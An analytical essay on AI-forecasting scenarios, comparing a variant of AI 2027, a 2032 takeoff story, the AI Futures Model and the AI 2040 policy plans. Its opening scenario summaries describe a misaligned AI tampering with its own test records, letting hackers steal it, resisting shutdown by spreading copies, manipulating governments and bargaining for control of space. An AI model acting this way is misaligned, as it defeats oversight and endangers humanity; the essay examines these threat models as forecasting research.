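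NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4 to 9 percent and gets better at detecting deception inside its models. Elaris had stuck with models that reason in readable text, because it values its reputation for reliability. It now uses NeuroMorph's methods to build Elara-3, which reasons in the faster, unreadable way but stays mostly aligned.

Agent-4, by contrast, is working against its developers, and in September it sees they may find out. It could copy itself out of the datacenter, but it would then have little computing power, no allies and no alibi. Chinese hackers often try to steal American models, and Agent-4 helps run OpenBrain's security, so it lets their next attempt succeed. At the Chinese company DeepCent it meets Deep-1, a misaligned model based on the stolen Agent-2, and the two begin working together.

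In October a whistleblower leaks the memo about Agent-4, as in *AI 2027*. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is dangerous. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and draws attention to anything suspicious about Elara-3, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. They still judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President has it shut down. China also freezes its copies of Agent-4, but by then Agent-4 has sent other copies to servers around the world.

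On November 5 Agent-4 publishes itself on the internet. It contacts leaders in several dozen countries and claims that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. The United States threatens sanctions against any government that runs Agent-4, and offers governments that accept inspections computing power and access to Elara-3. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, India and Brazil, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4. To make itself needed, Agent-4 secretly helps criminals and then helps governments fight them. It gains control of weapons as tensions rise.

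On December 4, Iranian drones hit an Elaris datacenter in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. Elara-3 persuades American leaders to seek a deal. The Americans destroy much of Iran's drone infrastructure but go no further. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner, now upgraded and renamed Deep-2, had hoped a wider war would cripple human defenses. Instead, they offer to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of space.

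The three AIs then design Consensus-1 to enforce an arms-control treaty and, secretly, the division of space. Governments switch off about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power until factories can produce enough chips that run only Consensus-1.

| Step | Assumption that carries it | Status in Veld's list |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies sell powerful agents early** | Rivals one month apart need revenue and investors | Independent variable: close race |
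| **Patients die** | Neuro-2 cuts a corner that its training rewarded | Follows partly from early sales; the accident is invented |
| **Alarm leads to laws and oversight** | Voters and officials treat four deaths as a warning | Partly close race, partly the minor assumption about government |
| **Elaris builds an aligned model** | One of several companies succeeds | Partly close race, partly the minor assumption about alignment |
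| **China gets Agent-4** | Agent-4 lets the thieves in | Independent variable: resistance |
| **Deep-1 cooperates** | Two misaligned AIs can rely on each other | Unlisted |
| **The AIs test each other** | A second American model is good enough to test Agent-4 | Close race |
| **The President orders the shutdown** | Officials act on uncertain evidence | Minor: government |
| **Other countries run Agent-4** | Agent-4 spreads copies and wins over their leaders | Resistance, with the minor assumption about persuasion |
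| **The United States avoids a wider war** | Leaders take good advice from an aligned AI | Minor: government and alignment |
| **Governments sign the treaty** | The AIs persuade them, and inspection methods exist | Minor: persuasion; the inspection methods are unlisted |
| **Humanity gets a quarter of space** | Elara-3 avoids risk more than the other two AIs do | Unlisted |

The two independent variables start most of the chain of events. The close race puts strong models on the market, and the resistance takes Agent-4 to China and then to the rest of the world. But the later steps, which determine how the story ends, depend mainly on the minor assumptions or on assumptions missing from the list.

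### How much do the minor assumptions carry?

If alignment is as hard as in *AI 2027* and Elara-3 is misaligned, the President would have one untrustworthy AI testing another, and would give the winner most of OpenBrain's computing power. In December the three AIs negotiating over space would all be misaligned, and nobody would represent humans. That resembles the race ending, where nearly everyone dies, so a change that Veld describes as slight might decide whether humanity survives.

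Veld attributes Elara-3's alignment partly to the close race, since having more companies at the frontier makes it more likely that at least one succeeds. If each of three companies had an independent 20 percent chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 49 percent. But the companies' chances are not independent, because they use similar methods and Elaris succeeds with the help of NeuroMorph's research. Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of the three fails is about 99 percent, so having more companies also makes a dangerous AI more likely. Veld accepts that greater variety has an uncertain effect on the outcome.

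Veld acknowledges that the rest comes from optimism. Elaris succeeds partly because Veld is more hopeful about alignment than the others on the project's team. A reader who was more pessimistic than most of the team doubted that Elara-3 would be so aligned, and Veld agreed that this part of the story reflected a personal view. When two stories have different writers, their outcomes can therefore differ because of the writers' views as well as the changed variables. Given the same two changes, Kokotajlo might have written a misaligned Elara-3.

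The government's competence also follows partly from earlier events in the story and is partly assumed. Because people have already lost jobs and patients have died, the public and the White House take the leaked memo more seriously. In the comments, Veld describes this greater "wakeup" as one of the main divergences from *AI 2027*. But a more competent government is also listed as a minor assumption, so readers can't tell how much of the President's good judgment comes from the wakeup and how much is assumed.

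The derivation is disputable too. MIRI also expected fiercer competition than *AI 2027* depicts, but predicted less "waking up" and less concern for safety. Two critics changed the same assumption in the same direction but expected opposite public reactions.

One reader of Veld's story doubted that people would care about four hospital deaths, and guessed that an AI would have to kill about 10,000 people by accident to cause such a shift. Even then, the reader expected people to demand a ban on AI and show no interest in alignment. Veld replied that there was a considerable probability of an inadequate or misguided response, but pointed out that the strongest measures in the story come from the executive branch, where defense and intelligence agencies tend to notice such dangers earlier than Congress or the public.

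By December, a government's competence depends largely on whether the AI advising it is aligned. Veld suggests that good decision-making spreads, because a government that consults an honest AI acts more and more effectively, while governments advised by Agent-4 or Deep-2 make steadily worse choices. Elara-3 talks American leaders out of ignoring the nuclear threats. If they had ignored the threats or hit Iran harder, Agent-4 and Deep-2 might have had the war they wanted.

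Persuasion helps Agent-4 find host countries, although their fear of American dominance gives them a motive anyway. It also helps secure the treaty. A reader asked why other countries would sign, since they should wonder why the United States was giving up its advantage. Veld answered that they had few alternatives and that all the AIs, which were superhumanly persuasive, were urging them to agree. If the AIs were less persuasive, the story would need another reason for so many suspicious governments to sign within a month.

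A reader raised a similar objection to the unlisted assumption about Deep-1, asking why Agent-4 doesn't take over the partnership if it is so much more capable. Veld replied that DeepCent's staff trust their own model more and would probably shut Agent-4 down if Deep-1 asked. But Veld conceded that a gradual merger would have been more rational, and that the merger in the scenario was abrupt partly for brevity.

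The division of space depends on attitudes to risk. In late November, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 percent. If they care only about the average result, fighting is worth roughly a tenth of space to them and they should accept any larger share, yet they get 75 percent. For Elara-3 to accept this, it must prefer a guaranteed quarter of space to a terrible war that its side would very likely win, gaining nearly everything. Veld explains that Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths and shares humans' dislike of gambling, whereas the other two are willing to risk annihilation for a large gain.

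Misaligned AIs have other bargaining advantages in Veld's account. They can exploit any field in which attacking is easier than defending, and they can break the law without anyone's permission. An aligned AI has the truth on its side and, if people recognize it as aligned, their support and computing power. These considerations are sensible, but they do not establish the 75 percent figure. A slightly less risk-averse Elara-3 could have kept most of space for humans, as Safer-4 does in the slowdown ending.

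### Why the closer race does so little harm

In the invented example of Alder and Birch, a closer race led to rushed testing. Veld also says that close competition makes companies reluctant to slow down and encourages them to spend less on safety, but in this story the closer race mostly helps.

Veld explains in the commentary that OpenBrain devotes only 3 percent of its computing power to alignment in *AI 2027*, so more competition can hardly reduce that share further. The other two effects of a close race are early sales, which alert society to the danger, and a greater variety of AIs, including Elara-3.

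This argument depends on the baseline. If OpenBrain had been spending 20 percent on alignment, a close rival could have done a lot of damage. Veld's result therefore applies to a company that already neglects safety and then gains competitors, and it is little evidence about whether competition is good in general. The rivals also behave better than the theory suggests. Elaris spends 7 percent on safety, and NeuroMorph more than doubles its safety share while falling behind.

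Competition can also do harm without reducing the safety budget. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends October training a weaker model, and its American rivals are too far behind to take advantage immediately. With Elaris only a month behind, OpenBrain's managers would have much more reason to refuse such a delay. In Veld's story, however, the President orders the shutdown, so the managers don't make that choice. The assumption of a more competent government therefore determines what happens at the point where race pressure would probably have done the most harm.

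The character of the rivals matters as well as their number. One reader argued that future versions should name real companies, because Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and possibly Meta have behaved differently, and the forecast would depend on which one led. Veld's plot supports this objection, since Elaris builds a trustworthy model partly because it cares about its reputation for reliability. If both rivals had been more like OpenBrain, the same one-month gap might have produced two more versions of Agent-4.

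### The two missing worlds

Two variables with two values each give four possible scenarios. The AI Futures Project has written only two of them, one where neither variable changes and one where both do.

Closing the gap between companies changes both endings of *AI 2027*, because the gap is part of their shared past. Resistance to shutdown changes only the slowdown ending, because in the race ending the committee keeps Agent-4 in use and it has no shutdown to resist. The slowdown ending is therefore the right comparison. Veld's story looks like a rescue next to the race ending, but that comparison adds a third difference, the decision to shut down Agent-4.

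| | **Agent-4 accepts shutdown** | **Agent-4 resists shutdown** |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals three to nine months behind** | Slowdown ending of *AI 2027*: humans and their AI keep most of space | Unwritten: probably the most dangerous of the four |
| **Rivals one month behind** | Unwritten: probably the safest of the four | Veld's scenario: humans and their AI keep a quarter of space |

In the unwritten scenario where the lead is long and Agent-4 resists, the theft would go much as Veld describes. DeepCent, which is two months behind OpenBrain in Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, would have the best AI researcher in the world as a secret partner for its own model. OpenBrain's committee would vote to slow down, but no other American company would have a model good enough to test Agent-4 or replace it. OpenBrain would have to start again with the weaker Safer-1.

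In the original, OpenBrain loses its lead by December because of that restart, even without a theft. Here the United States would fall far behind, and its advantage in computing power might not let it catch up before Agent-4 and its partner could take over. They would have much less reason to accept only three-quarters of space.

The other unwritten world has close rivals and an Agent-4 that doesn't resist shutdown. The early sales, the hospital deaths and the merger of Elaris and NeuroMorph all happen as in Veld's story. The President orders the shutdown, and it works. China never gets Agent-4, so DeepCent has only Deep-1, and no other country has a rogue AI to run. Elara-3 takes over OpenBrain's computing power and has a clear lead. The United States may still make a deal with China, but it can do so from a strong position and without a drone war, and humans probably keep most or all of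 space.

If these sketches are right, Agent-4's resistance causes the harm and the close race limits it. In the top row of the table, resistance turns a good outcome into a probable disaster. In the bottom row, it deprives humanity of most of space, but humanity survives because Elara-3 is ready to take over. The two changes interact, because the effect of resistance depends on the gap between the companies. These two large effects may partly cancel, but readers who see only the two published stories will find a moderately worse ending and may conclude that neither change matters much.

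The sketches use Veld's assumptions about alignment and government in the bottom row and those of *AI 2027* in the top row. This is a weakness, because these minor assumptions change along with the gap. A stricter version would hold them fixed in all four worlds. If Elara-3 were misaligned, the close race would offer no protection, and the safest world might become as bad as the others.

People can fill in such a table without writing complete stories. One reader used an AI to build a web tool that shows *AI 2027* and Veld's scenario as branching forecasts. The reader suggested that people add a branch wherever they disagree, without finishing the whole forecast. Veld doubted that such a structured tool could accommodate very different scenarios, but welcomed the idea of collecting them in one place.

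### An ending that returns to the baseline

Veld was surprised that the story ended so much like the slowdown ending after differing so much in the middle. In both, an AI aligned with the United States bargains secretly with misaligned AIs, and together they build Consensus-1 behind a public treaty. The Chinese government later falls, a world government under American leadership follows, and humans settle space. The main differences are how much of space humans get and how painful the treaty is to enforce.

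Veld had not planned this. An earlier draft ended without Consensus-1, and another had it enforce a treaty that served the interests of many nations, but both "ran into various problems." Veld suggests that the resemblance could reflect a lack of imagination, since the idea of Consensus-1 came from *AI 2027*, or "some genuinely interesting feature of reality."

Consensus-1 may appear in the race ending too because it addresses a real problem, which arises whenever several powerful AIs would gain from a deal but cannot rely on one another's word. Agent-4 and Deep-2 can trust each other at first because neither can seize power alone. The later deal with Elara-3 has no such protection. Elara-3 could become superintelligent, break its promise and dispose of the others, or the others could find a decisive weapon first. Inspections and switched-off datacenters help for a while, but they are expensive.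 A lasting deal needs an enforcer that all three AIs trust, and they can trust one that they design together. Veld compares this to people accepting a government so that their neighbors cannot rob them.

The resemblance is still weak evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on both stories, Veld started from the published one, and all three endings use the same device. It would be stronger evidence if writers who had never read *AI 2027* started from the crisis of December 2027 and came up with something like Consensus-1 on their own.

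Kokotajlo finds the pattern of upheaval followed by a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic." He takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the project's tabletop exercises, though these come from the same team. He also says the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a third world war. Before reading the story, he had not carefully considered how two misaligned AIs might cooperate after a theft, and he likes Veld's analysis of it.

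The similar ending also depends on Veld's choice to have the deal hold, which is unrelated to the variables. Veld writes in a note that the deal could plausibly hold or collapse, and that it is hard to say which is more likely. If it collapsed, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would try to take over, and a world war would follow. Veld chose the branch where it holds largely because it was "more tractable to model."

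That is an understandable reason for a writer, since a war between superhuman AIs is very hard to predict. But it means the published ending is one of two that follow from the same assumptions. If the two endings were equally likely, half of the futures that begin with a close race and a resisting Agent-4 would end in world war, and the other half would resemble the slowdown ending.

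## Changing the date: the 2032 story and the AI Futures Model

Veld's scenario for the AI Futures Project kept the year 2027 so that a new date would not complicate the comparison. Romeo Dean, another member of the project and a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote a story in which AIs take over all coding almost six years later than in the original. The project also built a numerical model that lets anyone shift the date by changing a parameter.

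In both the 2032 story and the AI Futures Model, the date is a result of other assumptions, so a writer who postpones superhuman AI by five years also has to change something that causes the delay. Scarce data, slower chip production or harder research could each cause the delay, and each may also change what happens afterwards.

### A slower decade

In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, Dean (2025) describes a workshop whose participants picked a year for superintelligence and then wrote a world to fit it. For this story, Dean instead worked out the year by extending trends in revenue, computing power and coding ability, and repeatedly asking whether AIs could do all of a company's coding yet.

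In the story, AI companies prioritize selling products. User data becomes the scarce input for training, so a company with more customers gets more money and better models. The four largest American companies together earn nearly $100 billion a year in early 2026 and $1 trillion by late 2028. Research moves more slowly. In early 2030, AIs resemble an unlimited supply of entry-level programmers and make AI research 40 percent faster. They improve slowly at long, complicated tasks because companies have no cheap way to score such work for training. They don't take over coding completely until January 2033.

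China triples its subsidies for domestic chipmaking to $120 billion a year. Its engineers progress at twice, and later four times, the historical speed of ASML, the Dutch company that leads in machines that print circuits on chips. By 2032 China has 200 million robots costing about $2,000 each, while the United States has 40 million costing $10,000 each. JD Vance wins the American elections of 2028 and 2032. By the 2032 election, AI is voters' main concern and unemployment is 10 percent. His government discourages companies from replacing staff with AIs, but mostly leaves their research alone.

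| | What the extra years explain | What Dean assumes separately |
|---|---|---|
| **Coding automation** | Nothing, since its slowness is what makes the date late | Scarce data; AIs that cope poorly with tasks longer than those they trained on |
| **Chinese chips** | Time to copy foreign machines and build factories | Larger subsidies and a pace well above ASML's |
| **Robots** | Time to build up large fleets | A source of cheap training data; much lower Chinese costs |
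| **Jobs and politics** | Years of job losses before AIs can do research | A government that responds with patchwork measures |
| **Alignment** | About a decade of work on one kind of model | Whether that work still applies to the model that matters |

The right-hand column contains most of the factors that determine how the story turns out. Dean has since changed his mind about some of them. He wrote the Chinese chip dates as a median forecast, but after talking to experts he thought there was only about a 30 percent chance of such fast progress. He also came to doubt that robots would learn mainly from simulated video worlds, as they do in the story.

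The political assumption is the least explained. In Veld's scenario, four hospital deaths and a wave of job losses are enough to produce new laws and oversight of the leading models. By 2033, Dean's voters have worried about AI for years, yet in the branch where America leads, the government still knows little about what the companies are doing. Five more years could just as easily have produced a well-informed government.

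### One date, two takeoff speeds

The story splits in January 2033 into two branches, one with a fairly fast takeoff and one with a fairly slow takeoff. Dean chose both from his own range of expectations, and he advises other writers to do the same.

In the fast branch, the leading American company's AIs invent "brain-like" algorithms that need about a thousandth as much data to learn. The company knows these AIs are misaligned and pauses for a month or two to work out how to make their successor love humans, then goes ahead because it fears rivals have the same algorithms. The successor is superintelligent by the end of the summer. It loves humans for a while, then loses interest, fills the galaxy with machinery for its own satisfaction and eventually takes the Earth as well.

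The slow branch depends on AIs that learn on the job. Their progress requires wide deployment and good research judgment, so superintelligence doesn't arrive until June 2035. China's chip output has grown eightfold since 2031 and the West's fourfold, which closes a twofold gap. China also has more researchers and robots. It takes the lead, survives American sabotage and aligns its superintelligence with the Communist Party's values. The United States surrenders once Chinese air defenses can stop its missiles.

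The branches differ in algorithms, takeoff speed, winner and alignment, but Dean derives the last two from takeoff speed. A fast takeoff favors the United States, which starts with more computing power, and leaves little time to keep control of the AIs. A slow one gives China time to build and everyone time to work on alignment. Dean warns that the story isn't meant to suggest China is better at preventing an AI takeover, but readers can't confirm this from the story because it has no branch in which America wins slowly or China wins quickly.

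Takeoff speed also explains less of the difference in alignment outcomes than it appears to. Both branches start with the same years of alignment research. That research remains useful in the slow branch because China trains its AI researchers in much the same way as earlier models, but it loses much of its value in the fast branch because the new algorithms work differently. In a comment on the fast ending, Kokotajlo suggests that efficient learning in brain-like AIs might come with unstable goals. If so, the kind of algorithm would cause the disaster, and a slower takeoff with the same algorithm might end just as badly.

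One reader thought the slow branch makes China's victory too easy. Even a superhuman air defense cannot stop a nuclear weapon hidden in a shipping container, and a losing country with somewhat weaker AIs could develop other cheap and terrible weapons. The reader compared this to 1994, when North Korean artillery aimed at Seoul helped deter a far stronger United States from attacking. On this view, the two countries would deter each other, so an industrial lead would not decide who controls the future.

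### Would the same events unfold in the 2030s?

Dean's fast branch supports Veld's claim that much the same events would follow in 2030 or 2035. Six years after the original, the setting is different, but an American company again has a misaligned AI researcher, collects evidence against it and carries on because of competition.

The slow branch differs from *AI 2027* in nearly everything, but it changes takeoff speed as well as the date. Separating their effects would require a scenario with a slow takeoff that starts in 2027. Nobody in the project has published one, though Dean's figures suggest how it might go. If the takeoff also took two and a half years, it would end in late 2029. At that point in the story, China has only prototypes of the most advanced chipmaking machines and about a fifth of America's computing power, so the United States would probably still be ahead. China's victory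 therefore needs both the late date and the slow takeoff.

So Veld's claim holds up reasonably well for fast takeoffs and poorly for slow ones. It also treats date and speed as separate choices, which they may not be. If full coding automation arrives late, chips, robots and alignment research will have accumulated for years, or AI research will have proved harder than expected. Any of these could affect takeoff speed.

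### A model with adjustable assumptions

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which Kokotajlo, Lifland and two colleagues released at the end of December 2025, calculates both the date and the takeoff speed. It divides the future into three stages:

1. **To an automated coder.** This AI could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. The model starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, of the "time horizon" of AIs: the length of coding task, in human working time, that they can complete with a given reliability. It extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for full automation.
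2. **To a superhuman AI researcher.** This AI would make human researchers obsolete as well. It needs "research taste," meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
3. **To superintelligence.** The model defines this as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model's main inputs are computing power, human labor, how much AIs speed up research, and how fast their research taste improves. Adding AI labor helps less and less when a company lacks the computing power to run experiments, and new ideas get harder to find. Some of the values come from data and the rest are guesses, so the project runs many simulations with values drawn from a range.

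A user can change one value on the model's website and see how the milestone dates change. The AI Futures Project says the five most influential parameters appear directly below the main graphs. In the announcement, Kokotajlo starts from his preferred settings, which assume that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. If he makes every doubling take equally long and changes nothing else, the forecast arrival of the automated coder is delayed by five years, to 2034. If he also uses the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, the forecast is 2030.

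Kokotajlo doubts that the other settings should stay the same, although changing only one looks like the purest form of the Method of Difference. He reads an AI's time horizon as the task length beyond which a company would do better to hire a human. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length then has an infinite horizon, which a trend never reaches if each doubling takes the same time. Someone who insists on such a trend must therefore mean something else by a time horizon, so the horizon needed for full automation has to change too. The software cannot detect this problem, which is the same one Goodman raised with the match.

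The simulations also bear on Veld's claim. A feedback loop in research taste at least as strong as the one behind *AI 2027* appears in 17 percent of all simulations, but in 35 percent of those where coding automation arrives in 2027. An early date is thus associated with a faster takeoff, partly because the project specified that coding and research taste should tend to improve together. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right. He suspects that a late takeoff might be extremely fast, because so many chips will have accumulated by then. Either way, changing the date while holding takeoff speed constant is a substantial assumption.

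### Where the five years came from

The AI Futures Project had published an earlier model alongside *AI 2027*. With Lifland's median settings, the version closest to the new model put a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder, in January 2027. The new model gave December 2031. With equal doublings, the old model gave September 2028, so the delay is three to five years, depending on the version. The project breaks down the five-year figure as follows.

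| Change | Added delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **New parameter values, mostly for the time-horizon trend** | About 1 year | Partly new evidence: slower progress than expected at 80 percent reliability accounts for 0.6 years |
| **Smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated** | About 2 years | A mistaken assumption, a programming error and a more cautious estimate |
| **Slower growth in computing power and staff** | About 1 year | Revised projections |
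| **Computing power for experiments counted as an input** | About 1 year | A factor missing from the old model |

The two-year item has two parts. The old model unintentionally assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, so if AIs doubled the speed of software research, progress would run twice as fast forever. In the new model, the gain wears off as the easier ideas run out.

The old model also overestimated how much AIs would speed up research before full automation. It estimated the speed-up in those years by interpolating between the present and the superhuman coder. Suppose full automation makes research four times as fast. Under the old method, AIs would have doubled its speed by the halfway point. The new model gives a lower figure. A programming error explains half of that gap, and the old model's more optimistic method of estimating those years explains the other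 half. The error can therefore account for only part of the two years, probably less than one.

According to the AI Futures Project, better modeling changed its authors' views more than new evidence did, and the breakdown supports this. The early date in the original story therefore depended considerably on a flawed account of how much AIs would help with research before they could do all of it.

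The four items add up to five years, with no separate entry for interactions between them. In a model where chips, staff and AI labor all feed into the same research, the effect of changing one should depend on the others, so the shares are best treated as approximate.

They also describe Lifland's settings. With Kokotajlo's, the date moved from about 2027 to 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for missing such distinctions. They compared the forecasters' old most likely year with the new model's output at median settings, and treated Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's opinion. The most likely year comes before the median because delays can be long but not negative, so switching from the first to the second looks like a postponement even when nobody has changed their mind. The real changes were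 smaller than the headlines suggested. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035.

### Behind schedule and ahead of it

*AI 2027* includes enough dated numbers to check against events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the story. In February 2026 they estimated overall quantitative progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and a July note raised this to about 75 percent.

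The average combines very different results. The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The result for coding time horizons depended on the baseline. They grew at 104 percent of the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 66 percent of the pace shown in a graph that the project had drawn incorrectly.

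AI's contribution to research fell furthest short of the prediction. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that it had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level by the project's own estimate, while the 65 percent mostly reflected benchmark scores and datacenters. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that they had lowered their estimate of how much AIs were already helping when the story began, so part of the shortfall came from a wrong starting point.

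Nine months later, the same project reached a very different judgment. After studying Anthropic for eleven weeks, METR had estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On a multiplicative scale, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, which they find is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

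The two judgments can both be true because they measure different things. The 75 percent figure is based on how far benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other measures have come since the story began, while the five-month figure is based on how much AI is speeding up progress now. Overall progress can be behind the story's schedule even if AI's current speedup is ahead of it.

That isn't the whole explanation, since the February grading included AI's contribution to research and found it far behind. Either the contribution grew very quickly in 2026 or the earlier estimates were too low. There is some evidence for growth. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR thought other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) notes that Anthropic's employees reported that AI's boost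 to their coding had risen from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months, though people tend to overrate such gains.

Based on the METR report and other evidence, Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Only three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched it, the median date for the superhuman researcher became February 2027. But the model's forecasts for next year are doubtful, because it had given so low a chance to what happened and they could not establish why. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates from mid-2027 to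 mid-2028.

The new forecast relies heavily on one company. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration at Anthropic ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis. The estimate falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes models from other companies. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. At the low end of the range, AI would hardly be speeding up research, and the claim of a five-month lead over the story would fail.

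### Writing against an ageing baseline

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo roughly stretches the story's calendar to fit a slower pace. Progress at 75 percent of the story's speed puts the automated coder in mid-2027, and 60 percent puts it in early 2028. A writer can't keep the plot just by changing the dates this way, because the order of events has changed too. In the story, China nationalizes much of its AI research in mid-2026, before AI speeds up progress as much as it apparently does now. The same update reports no sign that China has done so, which means the speed-up has come without the story's rival Chinese project.

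This matters for anyone who branches off from *AI 2027*. Veld's story and the slowdown ending both assume that project exists, so a new scenario built on them starts from a past that did not happen. It can still show what a close race or a rogue AI would do in the world of the story, much as a peaceful Britain of 1914–18 served Winter's purpose. Anyone using it as advice for 2027 would need to recheck every step that involves China.

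The meaning of a baseline can also change. Until August 2026, the project had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some members assumed that they would not. Since then, all its forecasts have described what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. They are now reference cases in the sense of the first section, not predictions of what governments will allow. Their dates can also become outdated quickly. In July, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) put superintelligence in 2030 if governments did nothing, and by November most of the same people expected a superhuman researcher in 2027.

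Dean's story became outdated even faster than the one it departed from. Its AIs make research 40 percent faster in early 2030. The November estimate for AI's contribution at Anthropic is already 70 percent. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but the story seems to be more than three years late on the assumption that sets its date. Dean co-wrote the November forecast. His slow branch now works only as a conditional argument that if something did hold AI back until the 2030s, the extra years would probably help China more than the United States.

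## AI 2040: government policy as the changed variable

Veld changed the state of the industry, and Dean the pace of research. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues released in July 2026, changes what governments do. The scenario, by lead author Thomas Larsen and five co-authors, starts from a world where companies would otherwise build superintelligence in about 2030. In 2029, the United States and China make an agreement that delays it until 2040.

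AI 2040 recommends that governments sign this agreement but doesn't expect them to. It assumes that they sign and predicts a safer 2030s as a result. But governments don't sign such agreements at random, and whatever makes them willing to sign might have made the world safer even without the agreement.

### Five plans after one election

In the story, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. By 2028, companies are building datacenters that cost twice the US military budget, and AI is the main issue in the presidential election. AI 2040 leaves open who wins, but the winner carries out the AI policy they campaigned on.

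On a Lawfare podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo ordered the options by speed. Plan D is the default, in which American companies let AIs improve themselves as fast as they can. Under Plan C, the companies use a few months of their roughly six-month lead over China to slow down for safety. Plan B adds measures to hold China back, from strict export controls to cyberattacks or even physical strikes. Plans A and S both require a deal with China. Plan A lets frontier development continue slowly and in public view, while Plan S halts it indefinitely.

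In a supplement to the scenario, Eli Lifland estimated how well most of these plans would work. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports his figures. "C+" is a version of Plan C in which the government imposes the slowdown through domestic regulation instead of leaving it to the leading company.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
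|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: verified slowdown** | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| **B: sabotage China** | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| **C+: domestic regulation** | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| **C: spend the lead on safety** | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| **D: race** | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| **S: indefinite halt** | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Part of "other" |

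The first three columns of numbers are Lifland's medians, assuming the United States attempts each plan starting in early 2029. He is "very much not confident" in the exact values but confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. A world without an AI takeover can still go badly, because a few people might use obedient AIs to seize power.

The last column gives the range across five of the authors. All five consider Plan D the most likely; Larsen gives it 50 percent and Lifland 25. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing another interview with Kokotajlo, report a slightly higher range of 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it."

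The plans nominally share a past and differ only in the American response, and that difference can be narrow. In Plan C, the president also spends a year talking to China and other governments, but the talks fail because the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its datacenters. In Plan A, it lets them in. The two plans therefore differ more in the United States' willingness to accept inspection than in its desire for a deal.

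### From a signature to a solved problem

In Plan A's main causal chain, China accepts the American offer, and the agreement leads to verification and slower research, which allow more time for alignment. Chinese leaders accept because they worry about job losses, unrest and rogue AI, and about what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first. Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, adds in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that China is losing the race, so it would benefit from an enforced tie.

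Neither side trusts the other, so each has to be able to catch the other cheating. According to Hamamoto, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents must declare them. An H100 is an Nvidia chip, used here as a unit of computing power, and 10,000 of them cost about $100 million. Within a year, inspectors account for every company with more than about 2,800 H100-equivalents. They can't trace roughly 1 percent of chip sales, but half of those chips turn up in datacenters visible from satellites. Both governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

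While this goes on, all new training stops. Customers can keep using existing models, because datacenters can run these models without being able to train new ones. According to Kokotajlo, limiting the bandwidth between chips would make training extremely inefficient. By the end of 2029, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its AI computing power.

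Research restarts in 2030 under an international body, the Consortium. Companies may train models only in monitored datacenters and must publish nearly all their research, so rivals and outside scientists can see what each company is doing. Regulators hold back dangerous advances in algorithms. In Plan A, AIs surpass top human experts in every field in 2035, compared with by late 2030 in Plan D, and governments then pause development again to work on alignment.

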